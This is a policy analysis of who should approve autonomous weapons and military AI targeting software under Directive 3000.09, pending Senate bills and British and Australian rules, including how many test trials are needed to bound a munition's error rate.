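Two other bills would set different thresholds. Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require certification by the Department's chief operational tester only for weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision". If engineers gave System A a radio link and a stop button, and an operator watched it throughout, the programme could argue that it no longer needed this certification. System A would still need approval under the directive, which exempts operator-supervised weapons that use lethal force only when they are used for defence.

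Senator Schiff's bill, S. 4697, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets. It follows the directive's exemptions closely but narrows some of them. A local-defence weapon would lose its exemption if the area it fires into includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, so a gun that is exempt at a desert airstrip would need review if it guarded a city's port. This is the most useful idea in the bills for basing review on both autonomy and consequences, because a planner can largely tell from a map whether the exemption applies. However, the bill covers only weapons that use AI, so it might not cover a munition like the Harpy if that munition ran on conventional software.

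### How sorting goes wrong

The simplest way to avoid the review is to describe an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. A missile that finds its target after launch still qualifies as semi-autonomous if its crews follow procedures to maximise the chance that only selected targets are in view when its seeker switches on.

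Suppose System A's operator enters the position of one radar, taken from yesterday's intelligence, and the munition searches a circle around that point. If the radius is 500 metres, the munition searches less than one square kilometre, and the operator has plausibly selected the target. At five kilometres, it searches about 79 square kilometres, a fifth of System A's original area, and if the radar has moved, it attacks whichever radar it finds in the circle. The programme can still write that the operator selected a target, because the directive sets no radius above which that claim is false.

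Schiff's bill would tighten this by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no "capability" to function as an autonomous one. Capability is harder to argue about than intent. But many existing homing missiles can lock on to something nobody selected, so under a strict reading they might all need review.

A programme can also delay the first approval by staying experimental. That approval is required only before formal development, so a team can put it off for years while it builds and tries out prototypes. The second approval still applies before operational use, but by then the Department may have paid for hundreds of munitions and a commander may be asking for them, which makes refusal harder. The Coons-Reed bill would move the first review to before "prototyping or formal development". That would prevent the delay, but officials would have to review many designs that would have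 failed anyway.

Splitting a weapon's functions between programmes is harder to detect. Suppose one office buys targeting software and another buys a semi-autonomous missile. Neither purchase looks like an autonomous weapon, but a later update lets the software send coordinates straight to the missile once an operator clicks to accept. If the software makes 120 recommendations an hour, the operator has 30 seconds for each, and an operator who accepts them in batches is letting the software select the targets. Whether the directive covers the combination depends on what the programme counts as part of the "weapon system", a term the directive takes from the Department's general dictionary. S. 4656 would cover the targeting software either way.

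The evidence for these three routes is the wording of the rules, not a documented case of a programme deliberately using one. The documented mistakes are by officers who thought the policy was stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal force against people. Allen reports both remarks in the CSIS commentary and answers that no such requirement exists. An officer who believes that policy forbids a weapon will not check whether it needs approval. Pelini's error is more striking because his office worked on defences against drones, some of which the directive expressly exempts from senior review.

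### The dispute over definitions

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn trace much of this confusion to the wish for a yes-or-no answer. They argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, which depends on the technology and on how people use it. One person who says "autonomous weapon" may mean a cruise missile that can navigate without GPS, while another may mean a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. Horowitz and Kahn believe such a mismatch contributed to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon's term is "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's term includes a ship's gun from the 1980s with a sailor standing by to switch it off, which few people would call fully autonomous.

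They are right about the engineering, as the munition with an adjustable search circle shows. But an official either signs or does not, so a rule about signatures has to set a threshold, and small changes in wording can greatly change which weapons need approval. The directive and S. 4656 both cover weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. Schiff's bill covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of that "or", a missile that identifies tanks by itself and then waits for an operator to choose one would count as autonomous. It would also fit the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which expressly allows the weapon to identify potential targets, so the definitions alone would not settle which category it belonged to.

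Measurable limits might work better. A rule could require senior approval for any weapon that may search for an unlocated target over more than ten square kilometres or for longer than ten minutes. Those figures are arbitrary, and designers would build weapons that fall just below them. But testers can measure area and time, which they can't do with intention. The directive already requires senior officials to check that a weapon stays within set limits of time and area, but only after somebody has decided that the weapon needs their review.

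Congress cannot borrow an international definition either. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that on 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted the report of its 2024 to 2026 sessions. Horowitz and Kahn write that the negotiators have agreed on how to characterise such weapons but not yet on how to define them. A characterisation may be enough for diplomats to continue talking, but a programme manager choosing between two purchasing routes needs something more exact.

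### How many systems officials have reviewed

By 2019 no senior review was publicly known to have taken place. The latest public figure, from 2022, is zero. Allen wrote in the CSIS commentary that no organisation in the Department "has even tried" to take a weapon through the process, which was then almost ten years old. In November 2023, Bajak suggested in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field large numbers of uncrewed systems quickly, might speed up such decisions. No figure after 2022 has surfaced, so nobody outside the government can say whether the 2023 version of the directive has led to more reviews.

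The absence of applicants is weaker evidence of a rigorous review than Allen suggests when he calls it perhaps the strongest proof. A demanding review might deter programmes from applying, but many may not have needed approval, since the directive exempts much of missile defence, one of the most widely accepted uses of autonomy. Some officers, like Pelini, thought the policy banned autonomous weapons. Others may have stretched the term "semi-autonomous" to cover their weapons. If exemptions explain the absence of applicants, the directive may be working as its drafters intended, but if programmes are misclassifying their weapons, it is failing.

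The exemption records would help tell these explanations apart. Suppose 40 programmes recorded an exemption last year and none applied for approval. Somebody should then check those 40 decisions, because nearly everything depends on whether they were right. If only two programmes recorded an exemption, either there is little demand for such weapons or programmes are not keeping the records. The yearly report to Congress, as DefenseScoop described it, would not settle the matter because it leaves out the weapons that programmes decided were exempt.

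## Choosing who signs

Rules differ on who should approve a weapon. Directive 3000.09 names four offices and requires three of them to agree at each stage. Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, would let the Secretary of Defense choose a single official and would leave the hardest cases to Congress. In Britain, riskier projects go to more senior levels of the Ministry of Defence for approval.

### The directive's four offices

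The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs sign at both stages. The third signer is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first stage and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second.

The Department of Defense gives no reason in the directive for this change, but the officials' duties suggest one. At the first approval, only a design and plans exist. The research chief oversees testing during development and the setting of minimum reliability standards for autonomy. By the second approval, the weapon exists and the Department is about to buy it in quantity and maintain it for years, work that the acquisition chief oversees.

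The fit is imperfect because the officials mostly verify test evidence at the second approval. They check that the weapon performed under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The research chief's office has followed that testing for years, but it loses its vote just as the final results arrive. It keeps a seat on the working group, so its staff can object but cannot block approval. Requiring both Under Secretaries to sign before fielding would fix this but add one more signature.

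In 2012, the Department of Defense had a simpler list, with the same three officials approving a weapon at both stages: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. One Under Secretary then ran both research and purchasing. The Department later divided that office, and its charter for the new acquisition chief cancelled the previous charter. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) lists changes in the Department's structure among the reasons for the 2023 revision, and Breaking Defense links the officials' new responsibilities to the split. The changing third signature is therefore probably a by-product of the reorganisation rather than a deliberate choice about oversight.

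The split doesn't explain why the Vice Chairman replaced the Chairman. A likely reason is that the Vice Chairman already leads much of the work of deciding which weapons the forces need, and so has more chances to learn about a programme like System A.

### One official of the Secretary's choosing

S. 4656 would require the written approval of one senior official "designated by the Secretary", who may not rank below an Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) describes this as approval by an Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman. The bill's text is broader, because it sets only a minimum rank. The Deputy Secretary would qualify, and the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force apparently would too, because they rank above the Under Secretaries. The Secretary of the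 Army could then approve targeting software that the Army had bought for itself. The bill also doesn't require the official to know anything about weapons, so the Under Secretary who runs the Department's finances is as eligible as the one who runs its research.

The Secretary's freedom to choose matters most after a refusal. Suppose the Under Secretary for Policy declines to approve System B because staff accept nearly all its recommendations within ten seconds. The bill doesn't stop the Secretary from designating a different official the next day and sending that person the same file. Under the directive, the Secretary would have to get the Under Secretary replaced or change the policy, which would require notifying Congress. The drafters could close this gap by requiring the Secretary to designate officials in advance for each category of AI use and to tell Congress whenever a designation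 changes while a request is pending.

The bill also puts two decisions in an awkward order for weapons outside its ban, such as the ship's defensive gun. The U.S. Senate text requires the Secretary to certify to Congress, at least 30 days before fielding, that the gun has passed legal review and realistic testing. The designated official's approval comes later, before operational deployment, and addresses many of the same questions. An Under Secretary who doubted the gun would have to contradict a certificate the Secretary had already sent to Congress, and few would do so. If the official signed first and the Secretary relied on that finding, the Secretary's signature would add something to the official's.

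### Congress as a signatory

System A falls under the bill's ban on autonomous weapons, so no official could approve it without Congress. Section 8 sets out how the Secretary could ask for an exception.

The Secretary would send a request with a classified annex to the Armed Services Committees of both chambers. In the annex, the Secretary must explain why semi-autonomous weapons cannot do the job and state the limits on where, when and against what class of target the weapon will operate. The Secretary must also describe there the safeguards against unintended escalation and the human judgment that will remain. The Department's General Counsel must certify that the weapon's intended use complies with the law of war.

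Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution, which has the force of law once the President signs it. The resolution qualifies for the fast route only if a member introduces it within 30 days of the request. If the committee has not acted 20 days after that, the resolution leaves the committee automatically, so it could be ready for the Senate floor within 50 days of the request. A senator can then move to take it up, and the Senate votes after at most ten hours of debate, with no amendments. The resolution would need only a simple majority, not the 60 votes that the Senate committee's defence bill failed to get in July.

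The House has no equivalent guarantee. The bill would move the resolution out of the House committee and onto the calendar, but it doesn't provide for a vote, so House leaders could block System A by doing nothing.

Drafting problems would make the route harder to use. Section 8 says the resolution must specifically name the system and its authorised missions, but the fixed wording for the fast route names neither and instead approves the weapon "described in the request" that the Secretary submitted on a given date. If the details are in the classified annex, the public could not tell from the new law what Congress had approved.

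The other problem is the timing of the vote. The ban covers development as well as use, and the Secretary may request permission to develop a weapon. But the fixed wording approves the weapon's "operational deployment". If Congress votes before development begins, members approve the use of a weapon that nobody has tested. If they wait for test results, it is unclear what permits the programme to build the weapon in the meantime. Holding one vote before development and another before deployment, like the directive's two approvals, would solve this.

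An authorisation would last three years. To renew it, the Secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits. Even if Congress voted to authorise it, System A would still need the senior official's signature, because the bill requires written approval for all autonomous weapons.

Congress is well placed to decide whether the country should have weapons that hunt for radars on their own, but ten hours of debate would not equip it to judge whether System A's library of radar signals is accurate enough. The resolution would work best if it approved a type of weapon and mission and left the technical judgment to people who can interpret the test report.

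### Britain, Australia and the Political Declaration

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to every kind of AI, so it would cover both System A and System B. Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the rating is critical, the decision goes to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. If it is major, the decision goes to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. Decisions on moderate or minor ratings stay with the organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate them further down.

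The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose assessors first rate System A critical because it might attack an airport's radar. Engineers add a rule that the munition must ignore any radar within five kilometres of a known airport. Assessors then score the weapon as though that rule always works, so the rating falls to moderate and the Army can approve its own munition. But a senior reviewer ought to ask whether the rule works and whether the list of airports is complete. JSP 936 gives special attention to AI that contributes to physical attacks, but the duty to refer such a project upwards still depends on the level of risk.

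Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that these officers make sure their organisation has procedures, training and a route for escalating serious risks, but do not develop, test or certify systems. The report lists 17 organisations that have appointed one, including the Royal Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office. The organisations' boards must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a yearly statement, backed by evidence, on how they are meeting the ministry's AI principles. The ministry calls its implementation "formative", and most risks are still managed locally.

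The official at the top of this structure has at least heard outside criticism. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record that the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, then Paul Lincoln, chaired a meeting that included academic ethicists and the head of Article 36, which campaigns for limits on weapons. Such a meeting is useful preparation for deciding what harm is acceptable, but it doesn't teach an official how a particular munition behaves.

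Australia makes whoever runs a system at the time responsible for it. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an Accountable Officer at every stage of a system's life. When a system moves from purchase into service, a new officer takes over, and the Department must document the transfer. The outgoing officer must first record and accept the system's risks and limitations and tell the successor about them. Officers may delegate work and authority, but they stay accountable for what their subordinates do with them.

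The Australian policy gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers, and sets no minimum rank. These people know the system well, but they also want it to succeed. The policy makes it easy to find out who was in charge of a system in a given month, but does much less to involve someone who has a reason to refuse approval.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) sets a weaker standard than any of these national rules. The United States developed this non-binding statement, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. They agreed that senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI with high-consequence applications. The declaration doesn't define "senior" or "high-consequence", or call for a signature.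 A government could plausibly comply by having a deputy minister review each major project twice a year.

Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary with the same title as the declaration, explain that the paragraph covers development and deployment but not use, which other paragraphs address. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. According to the commentary, senior officials must do more than oversee the defence establishment in general, and the reviews under Directive 3000.09 are an example of what is required. The commitment is broader than that example because it also covers high-consequence AI that is not a weapon, presumably including System B.

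The wording also weakened during 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February version, which called for senior officials to oversee "all" military AI with high-consequence applications. The later text dropped "all" and added "effectively and appropriately", which gives governments more room to decide how much oversight each system needs.

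### Five tests for a signatory

A good approving official understands the system, has no stake in the programme, can refuse approval without being overruled, answers to the legislature and has time to read the file. No candidate meets all five criteria. The table applies them to the US system.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the system | Independence from the programme | Power to refuse | Answerability to Congress | Time |
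|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Mostly from summaries | Moderate; wants results across the Department | Strongest in the Department | Direct | Very little |
| Under Secretary | Good in his or her own field | Depends on the post | Strong, unless the Secretary objects | Confirmed by the Senate and testifies | Some |
| Chairman or Vice Chairman | Good on military use | Moderate | Strong | Confirmed by the Senate and testifies | Little |
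| Service secretary | Good | Poor; the service wants the weapon | Strong but unlikely to be used | Confirmed by the Senate and testifies | Some |
| Field commander | Good on the enemy, weaker on the software | Poor once troops need the weapon | Real, but only over his or her own forces | Testifies, mostly about operations | Least in wartime |
| Independent tester | Best | Best | None unless a rule grants it | Reports to Congress | Most, if funded |
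| Congress | Depends on what the Department tells it | Good, except where a factory is at stake | Complete | Answers to voters | Little |

The acquisition chief has the clearest conflict of interest. That official's office exists to buy weapons and get them to the forces, so refusing System A would delay one of its own products. The pressure to approve has grown recently. The office's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, issued under the administration's new name for the Department, the U.S. Department of War, promises changes "to field systems faster". The Vice Chairman has a milder conflict. The U.S. Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* orders the Vice Chairman to begin dismantling the old process for agreeing on what weapons the forces need.

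So two of the three people who approve System A before fielding also have instructions to speed up the delivery of weapons, which leaves the Under Secretary for Policy as the only one whose main job isn't connected with getting weapons into service. This does not show that either of the other two would approve an unsafe weapon.

A conflict of interest matters more when fewer people must sign. Under the directive, an acquisition chief who approves everything cannot clear System A alone, because two other officials must also sign. Under S. 4656, the Secretary could make that same official the only signatory for System B, which would leave no check at that level. The bill should bar officials from signing for any system their own organisation is buying or building.

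The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Department's independent testing office, is the strongest candidate on knowledge and independence. Directive 3000.09 has the Director evaluate whether certain weapons met the standards for testing, but does not include the Director among the officials who sign. The certification in Senator Kelly's bill is a sensible use of the office, because the Director can certify System A's error rate and leave a political appointee to judge whether that rate is acceptable. The proposed budget cut could leave the office with too few staff to measure the error rate.

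A field commander is a poor choice to sign the approval. Commanders see firsthand the harm that delay causes, which is a reason to choose them, but it also means they will find it hardest to refuse. They have little opportunity to learn how the software fails, and the right place for their judgment is the launch order, which they already give.

Vacancies can weaken even a well-chosen office. The directive assigns approval to posts, so an acting official can presumably approve when a post is empty. S. 4656 does not specify whether an acting Under Secretary counts as being at the level of an Under Secretary. The Senate has not confirmed an acting official for that post, and one who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to please the Secretary. Barring acting officials from approving would stall urgent requests during a long vacancy. A better rule would let an acting official refuse a request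 alone but require a second, Senate-confirmed official to co-sign any approval.

### One signature or several

Requiring several signatures gives officials more chances to reject a bad weapon. Suppose System A's file contains a serious flaw and each official has a 60 per cent chance of noticing it. A single official would miss it 40 per cent of the time, but three working independently would all miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

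The officials do not work independently, though. The same working group prepares the papers for all three. If its staff leave out a failed test, all three officials may approve for the same reason, and the second and third signatures add almost nothing. People also read less carefully when they expect somebody else to catch the problem. If each official's chance of noticing the flaw drops to 30 per cent, at least one of the three will catch it about 66 per cent of the time, which is barely better than one careful reader.

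Requiring several signatures also blocks more sound weapons. If each official wrongly refuses one sound weapon in ten, requiring three signatures instead of one raises the share blocked from 10 per cent to about 27 per cent. These figures are invented, and real officials would probably ask for more tests before refusing outright, but refusals and delays still harm the crews waiting for the weapon.

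A single signature makes it clear who decided. If System B recommends a school as a target, Congress can call one Under Secretary and ask why that official approved the software. With three signatures, the policy chief can say the engineers were responsible for the weapon's reliability, and the research chief can say the policy office was responsible for the mission. Even when it is clear who approved the software, that official may not face any consequences.

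The directive could keep most of the benefit of both by openly assigning each official a part of the decision to sign for. For System A before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy might answer for the political risk of a wrong attack, the Vice Chairman for the military need and the limits on use, and the chief tester for the accuracy of the results. Any of them could still refuse to sign. At present the directive requires all three officials to verify the same list, from cybersecurity to training, so outsiders can't tell which official examined what.

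Three signatures of this kind seem worth the delay for an autonomous weapon with a warhead, since such requests appear to be rare. For software like System B, one well-chosen official is probably better, because there could be many more requests.

### Forty systems or four hundred

If an approving official needed 15 hours per system to read a long file, question the testers and meet the programme's staff, reviewing forty systems a year would take 600 hours. That is 24 per cent of a 2,500-hour working year, which is a lot for somebody who also runs a large part of the Department, but just about possible.

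The directive requires two reviews of each system, which adds to the officials' workload. If all 40 systems needed both approvals in the same year, the policy chief and the Vice Chairman would each spend 1,200 hours on them, or 48 per cent of their time. The research and acquisition chiefs would each spend 600 hours. As far as is publicly known, the directive's actual caseload has been far smaller.

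The wider coverage of S. 4656 could produce far more requests. Four hundred systems a year would take 6,000 hours, or 2.4 years of one person's work. Sharing them equally among the six Under Secretaries and the Vice Chairman would take each official about 857 hours. If one official reviewed all 400 in the original 600 hours, each system would get 90 minutes.

At that point officials have to delegate in some way. Most often, staff would read the file and give the official a two-page summary to sign. This keeps the senior name on the document but moves the real decision to whoever writes the summary. Letting a lower official sign would be more honest, but S. 4656 sets a minimum rank for whoever makes the determination. The directive doesn't say whether its signatories may delegate. Under the Australian rule, the senior officer stays accountable for what a delegate does, which would at least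 give officials a reason to choose their delegates carefully.

Another option is to copy the British and send only the most serious cases to senior officials. If one system in ten needed senior review, 400 systems would produce 40 reviews, and the load would fall back to 600 hours. This approach depends on assessors rating the systems accurately. Suppose 50 of the 400 systems should get senior review, but assessors underrate ten of them. Those ten would go to junior officials for approval, and no senior official would know about them.

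Checking a random sample would not help much. If a senior official pulled 20 of the 360 lower-rated files, the sample would more likely than not contain none of the ten. Checking the systems whose ratings fell furthest after assessors credited safeguards would work better, because crediting an untested safeguard is the easiest way to turn a critical rating into a moderate one.

Officials could also approve similar systems as a group. One approval might cover every program that ranks vehicles in drone video, if each passes the same tests. This would save a lot of time when the systems are alike. But a program that performs well in a desert may misidentify tractors as rocket launchers in farmland, so officials would have to specify which differences require a new review.

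### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon may soon be able to give these decisions to the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September and which would bring the forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

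The command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of what the Army or Navy does, such as buying equipment. Officials planned to discuss these powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress doesn't pass the law this requires, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

Vincent does not mention the approvals under Directive 3000.09, and the power to buy weapons does not by itself include the power to approve them. The nearest precedent is Special Operations Command, which also buys some of its own equipment. Under the directive, that command's leader, much like the head of a service, requests approvals but does not grant them. If the Pentagon follows that model, the new commander would ask for System A's approval, and the three senior officials would still decide.

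The risk is that the Department goes further and lets the commander approve such weapons as well. The same officer could then choose System A, buy it, declare it fit for service and perhaps order its launch. The Department could make this change by rewriting the directive, which the President has already ordered it to do for other reasons. S. 4656 would prevent the change, because a four-star commander ranks below the Vice Chairman and could not be the approving official.

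Even if the formal list of signatories stays the same, the command will probably make it politically harder to refuse. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth also ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned systems with a direct reporting line. An Under Secretary who doubts System A would then face a four-star commander and a senior manager whose jobs both depend on delivering such weapons quickly.

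## Assembling the evidence

An official who approves System A will probably never have seen it fly. The official relies on a file of designs, test reports and legal opinions, most of it supplied by the organisation that wants the weapon.

### Who prepares the file

If the Army is buying System A, it does most of the work to prepare it for approval. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes each armed service responsible for designing and testing its autonomous weapons, writing the tactics for their use and arranging the legal review. The service must also certify that it has trained operators to use the weapon with appropriate judgment.

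Offices outside the service check parts of this work. The research chief's staff evaluate developmental tests, which engineers run while they can still change the design. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves plans for operational tests, in which troops use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. The Department's AI office evaluates the AI components and issues guidance on testing them, and the General Counsel's office takes part in the legal review. The service then submits the weapon for review, and the working group helps the senior officials consider it.

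The Director might not evaluate System A, because that office covers only the weapons on its oversight list. If System A is not on the list, the Army judges the operational tests of its own munition, and the directive does not require an independent opinion on them.

### What the directive requires at each stage

The directive lists seven things for the officials to verify before formal development and seven before fielding. Grouped by subject, they are:

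| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the real controls, tactics and training |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to stay within set limits, or else to stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
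| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes after fielding |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon realistically, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
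| AI ethical principles | Plans exist for following them | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The first file consists mostly of plans. For System A it would describe how the munition recognises a radar, what it does at the edge of its 400 square kilometres, and how many trials the Army intends to run. The second file should contain the results.

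Two of the most important promises in the first file have no matching item in the second. Officials check that System A is designed to stay inside its search area and to account for an airport's radar, but the fielding list doesn't separately require proof that it does either. The directive's general testing policy partly fills this gap by requiring tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon completes its engagements within the intended time and area. An official should ask specifically for those test results.

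Neither list sets a numerical threshold. Testing must meet "a sufficient standard", which depends on how much harm a wrong attack could do. That is reasonable for a rule that covers many kinds of weapon, but it means two sets of officials could read the same file and reach opposite decisions. Gregory Allen wrote for CSIS in 2022 that each of the 11 requirements in the directive's earlier version called for "considerable evidence". No weapon had gone through the review by then, so he was predicting what officials would demand.

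### The eight requirements in S. 4656

Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, has a single list for weapons and software alike. Before operational deployment, the approving official must ensure that the Department has completed the following:

- realistic developmental and operational testing, under adversarial conditions "where feasible"
- legal and policy review
- a written account of the intended missions, environments and targets or decisions, along with known limitations, ways the system can fail, and assumptions
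- clear procedures for operators to activate, override or shut down the system, and the circumstances that require them to do so
- fallback procedures for when the system degrades, behaves oddly or fails
- logs and records good enough for a later investigation
- continuous monitoring after deployment
- training, doctrine and tactics

The third item may be the most useful, because it requires a programme to write down what its system cannot do. The directive's two lists don't require this, and they don't mention logs or fallback procedures by name.

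The U.S. Senate text, however, requires the Department to complete these items only "as appropriate to the application". Some flexibility is necessary, because a ship's defensive gun needs a way to stop it mid-engagement, while System B fires nothing and mainly needs a way for staff to reject a recommendation. But the phrase applies to all eight items, including testing. If an official decides that two weeks of trials on old intelligence reports are appropriate for System B, the bill sets no minimum that the decision would violate.

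The bill also addresses whether the Department has finished the testing, but it doesn't specify what the results must show. Testing has to be "sufficient to assess" performance, and a trial could meet that standard even if System B picked the wrong building one time in five. Few officials would approve the software after such a result, but the wording would allow it. Requiring the results to support the intended use would close this gap.

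The draft bill from U.S. Senators Coons and Reed sets a higher standard for tests. It would require the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that a system "functions as anticipated" against enemies who adapt. The research chief would verify systems at both stages but would no longer have to verify test results before fielding. The Director, who is best able to judge the tests, would therefore be responsible for them, but the bill doesn't make the research chief's approval depend on the Director's findings.

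### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but it reviews new weapons under its own policies. Directive 3000.09 requires this review for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, under domestic as well as international law.

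Lawyers mainly check whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, whether the weapon causes needless suffering by design, and whether troops can direct it at military targets at all. System A would probably pass because no treaty bans munitions that search for radars, its warhead is ordinary, and air-defence radars are military targets.

The review cannot establish whether a particular attack will be lawful. That depends partly on proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A lawyer working two years before a war can't know who will be living next to a radar on the night it is attacked, so the commander has to judge proportionality.

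Because System A picks its own targets, its legality depends partly on how well it can tell radars apart. Lawyers can't establish that themselves, so they have to rely on the test report. If the tests can't rule out an error rate of 5 per cent, the legal opinion has to allow for it.

Machine learning also makes a system harder to review. Suppose engineers trained System A on recorded radar signals. Nobody wrote the rule it uses to tell an airport's radar from a missile battery's, so a lawyer can't check it for mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report critical of such weapons, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can be wrong with high confidence in another, and that operators can't be relied on to notice.

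If engineers retrain the software on new signals, the lawyers' opinion covers a version no longer in use. Allen suggested that reviewers assess the process for producing training data and testing updates, so that each update does not need another senior review. Lawyers could do the same, but they would then be approving a method without having seen its future results.

System B falls outside the directive's legal review because it isn't a weapon. S. 4656 would require a "legal and policy review" but does not say what the lawyers should examine. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that relying too much on computer models may displace the judgment about context that proportionality requires. If staff stop asking who lives in a building because the software has already given it a score, the legal problem is in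 how they work, and a lawyer who studied only the software would miss it.

### What System A's tests can prove

Suppose testers fly System A 60 times against a mixture of military and civilian radars, and it never attacks the wrong one. They can say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its true error rate is below about 4.9 per cent. The munition may be excellent, but 60 trials are too few to prove it. If it made an error in 4.9 per cent of attacks, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 60 independent trials without one (0.951 to the power of 60 is about 0.05).

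After *n* trials without an error, the same method sets the limit at the rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. That rate is approximately three divided by *n*.

| Test result | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| No errors in 60 trials | 4.9% |
| No errors in 299 trials | 1% |
| One error in 299 trials | About 1.6% |
| No errors in 598 trials | 0.5% |
| No errors in 2,995 trials | 0.1% |

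An official who would accept one wrong attack in 200 should therefore ask for about 600 clean trials, ten times as many as in the example. A single error increases the number of trials needed. After one error in 299 trials, the Army would have to continue to 473 trials without a second error to bring the limit back down to 1 per cent.

Even a 1 per cent error rate matters if forces use the weapon often. Over 200 attacks, it would produce two errors on average, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one. A brigade launching 20 munitions a week would reach 200 in ten weeks. If the error rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one error would fall to about 18 per cent.

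Cost limits how many trials testers can run. If each trial cost $100,000, an invented figure, 299 trials would cost about $30 million and 2,995 about $300 million. Testers could save money by carrying the munition's sensor on an aircraft and recording which radar it would have attacked. They can also run thousands of simulated attacks overnight, but a simulation includes only the decoys and stray signals that its programmers thought of. That makes simulation much weaker as proof that few errors remain, though it is still good for finding them.

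### When combat differs from the trials

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the weapon will make in war. Both assumptions can easily be false.

Suppose the 60 trials were six layouts of radars, each flown ten times. If System A always behaves the same way in a given layout, the last nine flights in each layout add no information. The testers have six independent results, and the upper limit on the error rate is 39 per cent.

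The trials must also include objects that the munition could attack by mistake. If the range has no civilian radars, the official cannot learn from any number of flights whether System A would attack one at an airport. Testers also have to count missed targets, because a munition that never attacks would make no mistaken attacks.

Jamming and decoys are harder to represent. Suppose 299 trials produce no errors, but the testers jammed the munition in only 30 of them. The result supports a claim that the error rate is at most 1 per cent for that mixture of conditions. For attacks under jamming, the 30 trials support a limit of 9.5 per cent. If an enemy jams half of all attacks, the 1 per cent figure no longer applies to System A, because only about a tenth of the trials involved jamming.

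New terrain has a similar effect. A munition tested in a desert may encounter harbour radars, ship radars and signals reflected off buildings when it is used on a coast. Testers who ran more desert trials would be surer of its performance there but would learn little about its performance on the coast.

The error rate also depends partly on how the enemy adapts, so past trials can't put a reliable limit on it. Once air-defence crews discover which decoys attract System A, they will build more and may put them near things the attacker doesn't want to hit. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a programme can't exclude an error from its results on the grounds that the enemy caused it.

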